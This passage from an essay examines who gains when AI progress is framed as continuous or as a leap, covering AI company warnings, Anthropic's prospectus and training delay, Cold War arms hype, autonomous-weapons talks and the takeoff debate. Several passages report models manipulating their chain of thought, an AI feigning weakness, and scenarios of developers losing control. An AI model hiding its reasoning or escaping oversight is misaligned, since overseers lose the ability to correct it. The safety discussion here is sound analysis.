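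The essay also weakened the case for learning from each release. OpenAI's main way of checking its models has been to read their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki reported that this was becoming less reliable, partly because models had got better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they could do more without writing any. He called for mandatory safety standards enforced by outside auditors or governments, and hoped that companies would slow down voluntarily until those existed.

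Parts of the essay are good for OpenAI's business. Pachocki described GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than an earlier OpenAI model, meaning that it more reliably did what people would want. The essay's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other people's AI, and defence would be "a primary focus of OpenAI's deployment efforts". Five months earlier, Altman had mocked Anthropic by comparing its business to selling bomb shelters.

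But marketing doesn't explain the whole essay. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and a company would have little reason to advertise that. The chief scientist's essay raised alarm about the next few years, but OpenAI also published a calmer companion post about how its agents were already speeding up research. Fortune (2026) reported that the company used the post to stress that people still set its research priorities and that more than half of the successful tasks agents had spent four to eight hours on had needed human help.

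### Anthropic's steady curve and its step change

Amodei has argued since 2017 that progress in AI depends on a few inputs, chiefly computing power, data and training time, and much less on clever new methods. In early 2026, Amodei told Patel that progress had gone roughly as expected, give or take a year or two. Models had advanced from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and were beginning to do doctoral and professional work. Amodei put the chance of reaching "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. The phrase "near the end of the exponential" meant that this point was close, not that progress was about to stall.

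A few months later Anthropic was calling Mythos Preview a step change. That is consistent with a steady trend, since a model can be several months ahead of a trend that holds over a decade. Anthropic combined the two descriptions in its *Project Glasswing* announcement, which attributed the model's skill at security to its general ability to understand and change complex software rather than to any special method. If that was right, other companies would soon have similar models. The steady trend was therefore the reason for urgency, and the step change was the reason Anthropic was restricting access.

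Restricting access had commercial advantages. Glasswing's launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, the kind of customers an AI company most wants. Participants could use the model through Anthropic or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, with Anthropic's credits covering early use. The security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose shares each fell more than 5% the day after the leak, were launch partners less than two weeks later.

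Restricting access also cost Anthropic two months of general sales of its best model, on top of the credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The loss may have been smaller than it looks. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had underestimated how much computing power it would need, so it might have struggled to serve everyone anyway.

Outside experts did take the danger seriously. Stamos, whose firm is not among the named launch partners, called Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary". Anthony Grieco of Cisco said that AI had "crossed a threshold", but his endorsement is weaker evidence because Cisco was a partner with early access.

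### Do warnings of catastrophe sell AI?

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, communication professor Serazio (2026) makes the fullest case that AI companies benefit from warnings of catastrophe. Serazio argues that companies with enormous valuations have to convince investors that their products are enormously powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. If AI can do that, Serazio joked, it can surely handle your work emails. Serazio allows that the warnings could be sincere and still work as advertising, "intentional or not".

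Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the industry, told Nolan that OpenAI's 2025 post was "a way to hype AGI" and an excuse for releasing products without enough testing. OpenAI had described AGI in the post as one point in a series, so a continuity framing can draw suspicions of hype too. But OpenAI also predicted there that the world after AGI would probably differ more from today's than today's does from the 1500s.

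Many of the warnings are older than the products. Elon Musk said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon", and Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI at the end of that year. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, long before Anthropic existed. These fears therefore didn't start as a way to sell chatbots, though people can keep repeating a sincere belief partly because it has become useful.

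The computer scientist Newport thinks the warnings are wrong but doesn't think they are a marketing trick. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own and guesses that Silicon Valley's leaders hold something like a religious belief that AI will save the world or destroy it.

Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity, because quitting to issue a warning is a poor way to promote an employer's products. Coxon wrote that AI's builders sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio replied that the risks and the sales pitch could both be real, which is a fair answer if the claim concerns only the effect of the warnings. Judging that effect requires evidence of how customers and investors respond, rather than evidence of Coxon's motives.

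However, Serazio's own research on more than 70 television commercials for AI found themes such as entrepreneurship and efficiency, and described advertisements in which AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. If fear of extinction sold subscriptions, one would expect at least a hint of it in these commercials. Perhaps it works only on investors and large companies, who don't choose AI tools because of television commercials.

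On March 27, 2026, the day after news of the "step change" leaked, Tenable's shares were down 8.3% by mid-afternoon in London, Netskope's 6.3% and Zscaler's 5.6%. Investors evidently thought Anthropic's model threatened security firms, but analysts at the bank Berenberg expected "incremental advances" from it, with security features that were "not new in principle".

But Anthropic had already caused such a fall without announcing a leap. *Claude's Security Plugin Sends Cyber Stocks Tumbling* (Quinn) reported that shares in CrowdStrike, Zscaler and other security firms fell on February 23, when Anthropic added a feature to Claude, in limited preview, that scans code for flaws. Investors were already nervous about AI products competing with security firms. We can't tell from the price falls how much the words "step change" added, and a loss for Tenable's shareholders doesn't mean that Anthropic's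 shareholders gained.

### What did Anthropic tell investors?

Coxon's warning came while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. In *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), Semafor called the possible end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and asked how the lawyers would handle it. In its prospectus, published on October 26, Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident, and that Anthropic might become worse at measuring how well aligned its models were.

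The risk section of Anthropic's filing ran to about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills. Length is a poor measure of how much a company has to fear, though. Much of Anthropic's document is repetition, and the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words even though its technology poses no existential threat.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic had played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly, treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. On Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic therefore presented self-improving AI to investors as a reason to buy shares, while listing possible catastrophe as a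 risk.

This counts against the simplest version of the sales-pitch theory. If Anthropic's executives believed that talk of extinction raised the share price, the prospectus was the obvious place for more of it. Liability complicates the comparison, because lawyers try to keep a prospectus dull and a company can't boast in one as safely as in an essay. Still, the difference in tone suggests that Anthropic wants investors to know it for powerful AI and would rather not dwell on the danger.

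Warnings can also turn the public against AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the investor Baker blamed Amodei for the public's negative view of AI and for some of the opposition to new data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Fortune (2026) cited in September, 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. But 77% were worried about their electricity bills, so Amodei deserves little of the credit or blame for the opposition.

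### Are companies trying to capture their regulators?

*Regulatory capture* is when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in a post of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had called AI a "real and mysterious creature". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that the company and the administration wanted the same thing, and that managing AI's effects should be "a matter of policy over politics" (Nextgov, 2025, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*).

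In August 2026, Sacks repeated the charge that Anthropic is trying to frighten the government into passing rules so strict that only Anthropic can easily comply, which would drive out start-ups and open-source developers. That would be a very large benefit from framing AI advances as discontinuous. We can partly check the charge against Anthropic's record on legislation.

The evidence for Sacks's theory is mixed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and fines them for breaking their commitments. The bill exempts start-ups and smaller companies, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. But Anthropic also noted that the bill would formalise what it and other large developers were already doing. Supporting it therefore required little change from Anthropic, and doesn't show that the company would accept a more burdensome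 rule.

Anthropic was less keen on a stricter California bill the year before. Amodei had "mixed feelings" about it, fearing that its precise tests would soon be out of date, and said Anthropic didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition", KQED reported. A company that wanted rules to keep out rivals should have preferred the stricter bill. That theory fits OpenAI even less well, since it lobbied against the bill and tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

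By autumn 2026 the large companies were closer to agreement. Clark published a joint statement in which senior figures at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, among others, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These competitors may agree because they are seeing the same alarming results, but they would also all benefit from a limit that kept newcomers from overtaking them. The details of any limit therefore matter more than the request itself, since a limit that bound only the most advanced companies would instead help others catch up.

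Stricter government control can also hurt the company that calls for it. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that, by June 2026, the government's power to shut off Anthropic's strongest models had become a problem for the company's pitch to investors. If Anthropic was trying to capture its regulator, this suggests it was having little success.

### Did the pretraining delay cost anything?

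Warnings are easy to issue, so a company that gives something up provides better evidence that it means them. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining* its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Anthropic therefore went further than the filing had suggested, while it was asking the public to buy its shares.

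The delay probably gained very little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thought this figure slightly too low. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

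Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants AI research paused as soon as possible, so it was likely to find six weeks inadequate. Its estimates come from its own model of AI progress and have wide uncertainty. But it gave Anthropic credit for the waiting period, which makes its low figure for the delay harder to dismiss as hostility.

Anthropic may have given up more than two or three days of business for two or three days of extra safety, because a model that arrives six weeks late can lose customers to a rival even if research hardly slows down. But Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, and Amodei's own account of recruitment suggests that a reputation for restraint brings in staff and some customers. Without knowing what the delay cost in sales, we can't tell whether it was a real sacrifice or a cheap way to look responsible. We will learn more from the waiting period if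 Anthropic keeps to it after a competitor has pulled ahead.

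## What do militaries and arms makers gain from each framing?

When military officials ask legislators for money or faster buying, they tend to describe a technology as a break with the past. Last year's budget and procedures look inadequate if a rival has leapt ahead or a new kind of war has begun. When someone proposes a new law, the same officials tend to describe the technology as an extension of weapons they already have, which suggests that existing law is enough. Both arguments help arms makers, since the first brings them orders and the second leaves them free to sell.

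Both claims can be true of the same weapon. A drone can change how armies fight without changing who is legally responsible when it kills someone. But claims that a weapon breaks with the past have often been wrong, as three cases from the Cold War show.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik 1, in October 1957. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent, so many Americans concluded that the Soviets had pulled ahead in missiles. A month later, an expert panel, the Gaither Committee, recommended that President Eisenhower spend about $44 billion more on defence over five years, with more than half going to fallout shelters. In August 1958, US intelligence thought the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later, and the Air Force's estimates were higher. Senator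 John F. Kennedy began to talk of a "missile gap" and made it a theme of the 1960 presidential campaign.

There was no such gap. By September 1961, spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, and US analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four. Sputnik had been a real first, but a single launch is weak evidence of how many missiles a country has built. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages.

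The US had made a similar mistake about bombers. In 1956 a U-2 spy plane photographed the entire Soviet bomber fleet at one base, but analysts assumed that other bases had bombers too. The US Air Force expanded its own bomber fleet to more than 2,500 aircraft.

The claim of a missile gap gave Kennedy a campaign issue and gave the Air Force and its suppliers an argument for more missiles. It's harder to say how much money the claim brought in. Eisenhower had seen no sign of a large Soviet build-up in the U-2 photographs and rejected most of the spending the Gaither Committee recommended. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, yet Kennedy asked Congress for more missiles the following month. The US eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Alarm about the gap may have persisted despite the evidence, or Kennedy may have wanted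 the missiles for other reasons.

The clearest beneficiary of the Sputnik alarm is the research agency now called DARPA. Eisenhower created it in February 1958 in response to the launch, and its budget for 2026 was $4.3 billion.

### The perceptron

In July 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, a learning machine devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, a large IBM computer simulating a perceptron learned only to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right, after about 50 attempts.

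A perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. When the output is wrong, it adjusts the weights. This lets it learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. But a single layer of perceptrons can't learn some very simple patterns.

Suppose a perceptron should answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. It must answer "no" when both are off, so the threshold can't be below zero. It must answer "yes" to either input alone, so each weight must be above the threshold. But then the two weights together are also above the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are on.

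Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Interest in neural networks fell sharply afterwards, though historians disagree about how much the book contributed.

Rosenblatt gained publicity and military money to build the Mark I, a physical version of the perceptron. The Central Intelligence Agency tested it in the early 1960s for spotting ships and aircraft in aerial photographs. The Navy was already backing Rosenblatt when it made the announcement, so the dramatic description can't have been the only reason for the funding.

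Some of the Navy's predictions look better now than they did in 1970. Computers can talk, write and recognise faces using networks descended from the perceptron. The Navy had presented Rosenblatt's promising method as a nearly finished machine, but building these computers took half a century, many more layers, better training methods and far more computing power.

### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

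In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build what it called an "epoch-making computer", which would run many processors at once and reason by formal logic. The ministry called it the Fifth Generation project, implying a step as large as the change from vacuum tubes to transistors.

Many American officials saw Japan's project as another Sputnik. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which it spent $1 billion over ten years. The agency promised a driverless land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage naval battles. Britain responded with its own research scheme, the Alvey Programme.

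The Japanese lead never appeared. The Fifth Generation project advanced the study of parallel logic programming but failed commercially, partly because ordinary computers improved so quickly that its specialised machines had little advantage. The American programme didn't produce the promised machine intelligence either, and DARPA cut its spending on AI in the late 1980s.

University laboratories and contractors such as Martin Marietta, which built the driverless vehicle, still gained years of funding. The public also benefited, because later work on self-driving cars built on the vehicle research. Exaggerating a threat can bring money to useful research, though officials who were honest about the threat could have chosen that research on its merits.

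### Are autonomous weapons a new kind of weapon?

In the debate over autonomous weapons, campaigners usually describe the weapons as a break from the past, while the major military powers describe them as a continuation of existing ones. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which AI researchers called for a ban on offensive weapons that choose and attack targets beyond meaningful human control. The researchers described autonomous weapons as the "third revolution in warfare", after gunpowder and nuclear arms, and said they were years away rather than decades. The comparison with nuclear arms suggested that autonomous weapons also needed their own treaties.

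The US government replies that such weapons are already familiar. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, it defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. That definition covers Phalanx, a gun that automatically shoots at missiles approaching a ship, and the Navy's Aegis air-defence system. Both have been in use "for decades without controversy", according to the submission.

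The definition deliberately ignores how intelligent the machine is. American diplomats compared the software to a rocket engine, arguing that the law of war governs how people use a rocket, whether its fuel is solid or liquid. They also argued that technical definitions soon go out of date, and that new restrictions could leave armies using older, less accurate weapons that kill more civilians.

The comparison with Phalanx is weaker than it looks, because Phalanx defends a small area against fast-moving objects and its operators have a good idea of what it will fire at. A drone that searches a city for people to attack may meet situations its designers never considered. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for a ban on systems whose effects people can't adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The ban proposed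 in the 2015 letter covered only offensive weapons, which already addressed part of the American reply.

In its submission, the United States also acknowledged that autonomous weapons are "fundamentally different from other weapons" because people rely on them to choose targets, and accepted that designers should therefore consider the laws of war during development. This is consistent with the argument from Phalanx, since the difference could be both real and decades old. But it makes it harder to argue that autonomy raises no special legal questions.

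Arms makers can benefit from uncertainty about which weapons count as autonomous, because they can advertise autonomy to buyers while diplomats discuss it as a future problem. The Congressional Research Service (2021) noted that the international talks on autonomous weapons exclude existing weapons, so the countries involved treat any possible ban as pre-emptive. Yet the Israeli manufacturer IAI describes its Harpy, a weapon that circles an area before attacking, as fully autonomous, and Israel has exported it to China, India and three other countries.

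### Directive 3000.09

The US military's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

Weapons that resemble existing defences can avoid that review. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists exemptions for supervised systems that defend bases against sudden, large-scale attacks, and for systems that protect crewed vehicles or drones by attacking objects rather than people. Developers therefore benefit from continuity, because a weapon that counts as a familiar defence needs fewer approvals.

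The review may have had little effect even on other weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had ever needed the review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or officials had waived the review, which they can do "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, criticized the updated directive for keeping this exception. The 2019 statement doesn't cover later years, but a reassuring policy is weaker evidence of restraint if no weapon has had to go through the review, its strictest requirement.

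The American submission conceded that an operator who reflexively approves a machine's suggestions exercises little "human judgment." The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes something close to this in Gaza, where Israel's Lavender system generated tens of thousands of potential human targets and operators often spent about 20 seconds on each. Because people approved the strikes, Lavender wouldn't count as an autonomous weapon under the American definition. A debate about whether fully autonomous weapons are new can therefore miss how AI has already changed targeting.

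The argument that existing law is enough also affects AI companies. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon rejected extra contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on access for "any lawful use". Such limits are unnecessary if current law covers everything important, but if it has gaps, a contract may be one of the few ways to fill them.

### The Geneva talks

The international talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus. The American position has hardly changed. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework". At a meeting in March 2026, American diplomats still opposed a binding standard of "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

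Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the US, Russia and Israel considered existing humanitarian law sufficient. The Red Cross disagreed, saying the law didn't adequately address the specific risks of autonomous weapons. More than 100 states wanted a new law because these weapons raised entirely new challenges, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relayed a Guardian report.

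The conference ended early on Saturday, November 21. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) tracks how the proposed mandate changed over the conference's last days. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, but the sequence of drafts is informative whichever side one takes.

| When | What the draft asked states to do |
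|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol or some other instrument |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions, with its legal force left open |
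| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Both framings appeared in the argument over what a new agreement would do. Diplomats need only "clarify" or "codify" existing law if autonomous weapons are an extension of older ones, but need to write new rules if they are a new kind of weapon. By Thursday the draft mostly reflected the first view, and allowed new rules only "where necessary".

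The final decision gave states until 2028 to negotiate a possible agreement but didn't commit them to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" while conceding that people could take a more pessimistic view. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

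The US and Russia gained two more years without new restrictions and kept their ability to block a treaty. That ability came from the consensus rule, though the continuity framing gave them a respectable legal reason to use it. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Most other governments weren't persuaded. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where no country has a veto, a resolution on military AI passed by 166 votes to 5 despite American and Russian opposition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

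### The Pentagon's "autonomous and robotic revolution"

At home, American defence officials talk about the same technology very differently. In November 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised to overhaul how the military buys weapons. "We won't do incremental improvements," he told an audience that included the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth: Pentagon 'Fundamentally Reshaping' Weapons Buying Process*. He used the word "speed" more than 25 times in an hour.

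In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy that predicted a change in the character of military affairs. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Hegseth calling this change "a race" in which the US must build on its lead. Kennedy had said the US was behind, but claiming a discontinuity can justify urgency even for the country in front, because a lead built on older weapons may soon matter little.

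The strategy created seven "Pace-Setting Projects", expanded computing power and demanded wider access to military data. The law firm Holland & Knight told clients about it in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), subtitled "A New Era for Defense Contractors". The firm also benefits from a new era, since its clients will need advice on the new rules.

In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. "The autonomous and robotic revolution has enormous implications", he said, for equipment, doctrine and organisation. The command would have some of the powers of a separate armed service, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A related project on the future of war will have Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, a founder of the weapons company Anduril, among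 its directors. Musk signed the 2015 letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. He and Luckey will help identify the technology that the military needs, which their companies could then sell to it.

The claim of urgency may also shift power within the government. A November 30 memo set October 1, 2027 as the date for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. Creating the command properly requires legislation, but *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders had a fallback: if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano) likewise describes the January strategy as changing who makes decisions, as well as what equipment they use.

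Hegseth named the team setting up the command Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which an outnumbered English army beat the French with "a new technology", the longbow. The longbow was not new, since English archers had used it to defeat a French army at Crécy in 1346. Vincent added that France went on to win the war. The example suits the less dramatic argument that a cheap, familiar weapon can beat an expensive one if an army trains enough people to use it.

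The new command has precedents too, and Tucker (2026) observed in *The Pentagon’s autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* that it was "not starting from scratch". In 2023 the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in Foreign Affairs that new technology had not revolutionised the war in Ukraine, because losses and advances were within the range of earlier wars. That argument has weakened as drones have come to cause a large share of the casualties. But even Hegseth stressed the ability to adapt, and said the lesson of Ukraine was not that one type of drone wins wars. His view supports spending on training and repeated small improvements at least as well as it supports talk of a revolution.

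### Sputnik moments and Manhattan Projects

People who want governments to spend more on AI often compare AI advances to Sputnik. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's best publicly available one at a much lower price. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has backed Anduril, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Amodei disagreed, describing DeepSeek's low costs as an expected point on an existing curve of falling costs, though he had an interest in playing down a competitor.

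The comparison with Sputnik was also poor because the Soviet Union had put a satellite in orbit before anyone else, whereas DeepSeek was catching up with a kind of model that OpenAI had released four months earlier. OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor. R1 showed that the American lead was short, which mattered for policy, but not that China had taken the lead.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is an even more ambitious comparison. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. It also proposed multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would be the likely beneficiaries. A year later, President Trump compared the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up science with AI, to the Manhattan Project in urgency. The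 Department of Energy runs the programme, and several of the department's laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project.

Arms makers also compare AI to the atomic bomb. In 2023 Alex Karp, the head of the military software company Palantir, wrote a New York Times essay called "Our Oppenheimer Moment", after the physicist who led the bomb's design. Karp argued that the US should keep building AI weapons despite the dangers. Palantir would profit if the government agreed, but Karp had also argued for working with the military when that was unpopular in Silicon Valley.

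*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), one of the best-known objections to an AI Manhattan Project, argued that an open American bid for superintelligence would alarm China and invite sabotage. It was written by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the defence contractor Scale AI, who all thought AI could be as important as the atomic bomb. Wang had reason to want more military spending on AI, and weeks earlier he had bought a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". He objected to a single all-out project because rivals might try to stop it before it succeeded.

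## What do campaigners and safety researchers gain from each framing?

Safety researchers who expect AI to leap ahead suddenly can argue that people must solve the hardest problems soon, before the leap. Those who expect steadier progress can argue that today's models are worth studying because later ones will resemble them. Campaigners for strict AI laws tend to stress how abnormal AI is, while think tanks that oppose those laws tend to stress how familiar it is. But framing is a poor guide to how worried someone is, because several well-known arguments that AI will lead to catastrophe assume smooth progress, and some reassuring arguments depend on a break in the trend.

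### The takeoff debate

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated on a blog how AI would overtake people. MIRI published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which people built on each other's inventions for decades and no single day marked the change. Yudkowsky expected a takeoff lasting between a few hours and a few years. He thought an AI good at AI research would design an even better researcher, and that this would repeat until one system surpassed all of humanity. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion or, less formally, "FOOM".

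Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, took Hanson's side in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it doubled over any one-year period. World output now grows about 3% a year and takes about 25 years to double, while doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year. Christiano called this a "slow takeoff", though the world economy has never grown nearly that fast. If the prediction is right, people will see AI transforming the economy before any system is powerful enough to take over.

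The blogger Scott Alexander set out Christiano's case for gradual progress in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). Anyone who can build a remarkable machine this year could probably have built a slightly worse but still very useful one last year, so transformative inventions should have impressive predecessors. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

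Yudkowsky replied that smooth progress might not look smooth to the people living through it. If an AI's IQ tripled every year, only a few specialists would notice when it went from 5 to 15, but everything would change in the year it went from 66 to 200. Regulation could also hide the warning signs. A government can keep self-driving cars off the road for years, so that they add nothing to economic growth, but a dangerous AI would act without approval. It might also pretend to be weaker than it was.

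Yudkowsky also expected the underlying progress to jump, because some inventions don't work at all until they work very well. Nobody built a feeble nuclear bomb before the real one. The number of neurons grew about fourfold from monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only humans developed mathematics and built spaceships. Alexander calculated that the seven million years between chimpanzee and human are the same share of 500 million years of animal evolution as about one year is of the history of AI.

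Christiano answered that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not scientific ability, so a small change that would have made apes good at technology could go unused for millions of years. Alexander compared this to a company that makes brilliant products but has no sales department. When it opens one, sales leap. AI companies want useful machines, so they are unlikely to ignore such an easy improvement for long. They will also build AI that is mediocre at improving itself before they build AI that is brilliant at it.

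This argument persuaded Alexander to give the chimpanzee example little weight. It's a good argument against enormous leaps but a weaker one against moderate leaps, because companies can overlook a valuable method for years. OpenAI's first reasoning models, for example, brought more than a year's usual progress at once.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a forecast that would test their views before takeoff. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded that he gave less than an 8% chance to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. If we treat those figures as exact, a gold medal should double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's, because he thought it twice as likely. If no AI had won gold by then, Christiano's relative credibility would have risen by only about a tenth (92% divided by 84% is about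 1.1).

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced models that had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This slightly favours Yudkowsky. Christiano had already said that neither he nor Yudkowsky had studied the question carefully enough for anyone to change their mind a lot. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) added that both models had solved the same five of the six problems, none of them harder than problems AI could already solve. An AI can also surprise people at mathematics without being anywhere near an intelligence explosion.

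### Which arguments for catastrophe need a leap?

Yudkowsky's original scenario, in which one AI overpowers everyone, depends on a sudden jump in capability. If AI improves gradually, the leading system will have rivals nearly as strong as itself and can't easily overpower them all.

MIRI's president, Nate Soares, later predicted a leap that doesn't depend on AI improving itself, which he called a "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem*. In this scenario, an AI becomes skilled far outside the situations it was trained on, mastering physics, biotechnology and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. The training that made it obedient doesn't carry over to those new situations, so its developers lose control of it just as it becomes dangerous.

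Soares's main analogy is again evolution, which led our ancestors to reproduce by making them enjoy food and sex. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms instead of pursuing reproduction for its own sake. Soares thinks a machine's abilities spread further than its obedience because accurate thinking helps with almost any goal, so many kinds of training teach it. He thinks nothing comparable pulls a machine's goals towards the ones people want it to have.

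This argument depends on timing. If obedience broke down gradually over several generations of AI, developers would see it failing in systems too weak to do much harm. Soares expects the abilities and the failure of obedience to arrive together. Other researchers reject the premise and think obedience could spread further than abilities do. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

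Christiano's own worry, described in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like", doesn't require a leap. In this scenario, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue slightly wrong goals, such as raising a measured score instead of improving what the score was supposed to measure. Each step looks reasonable, but people eventually find that they can't take back control.

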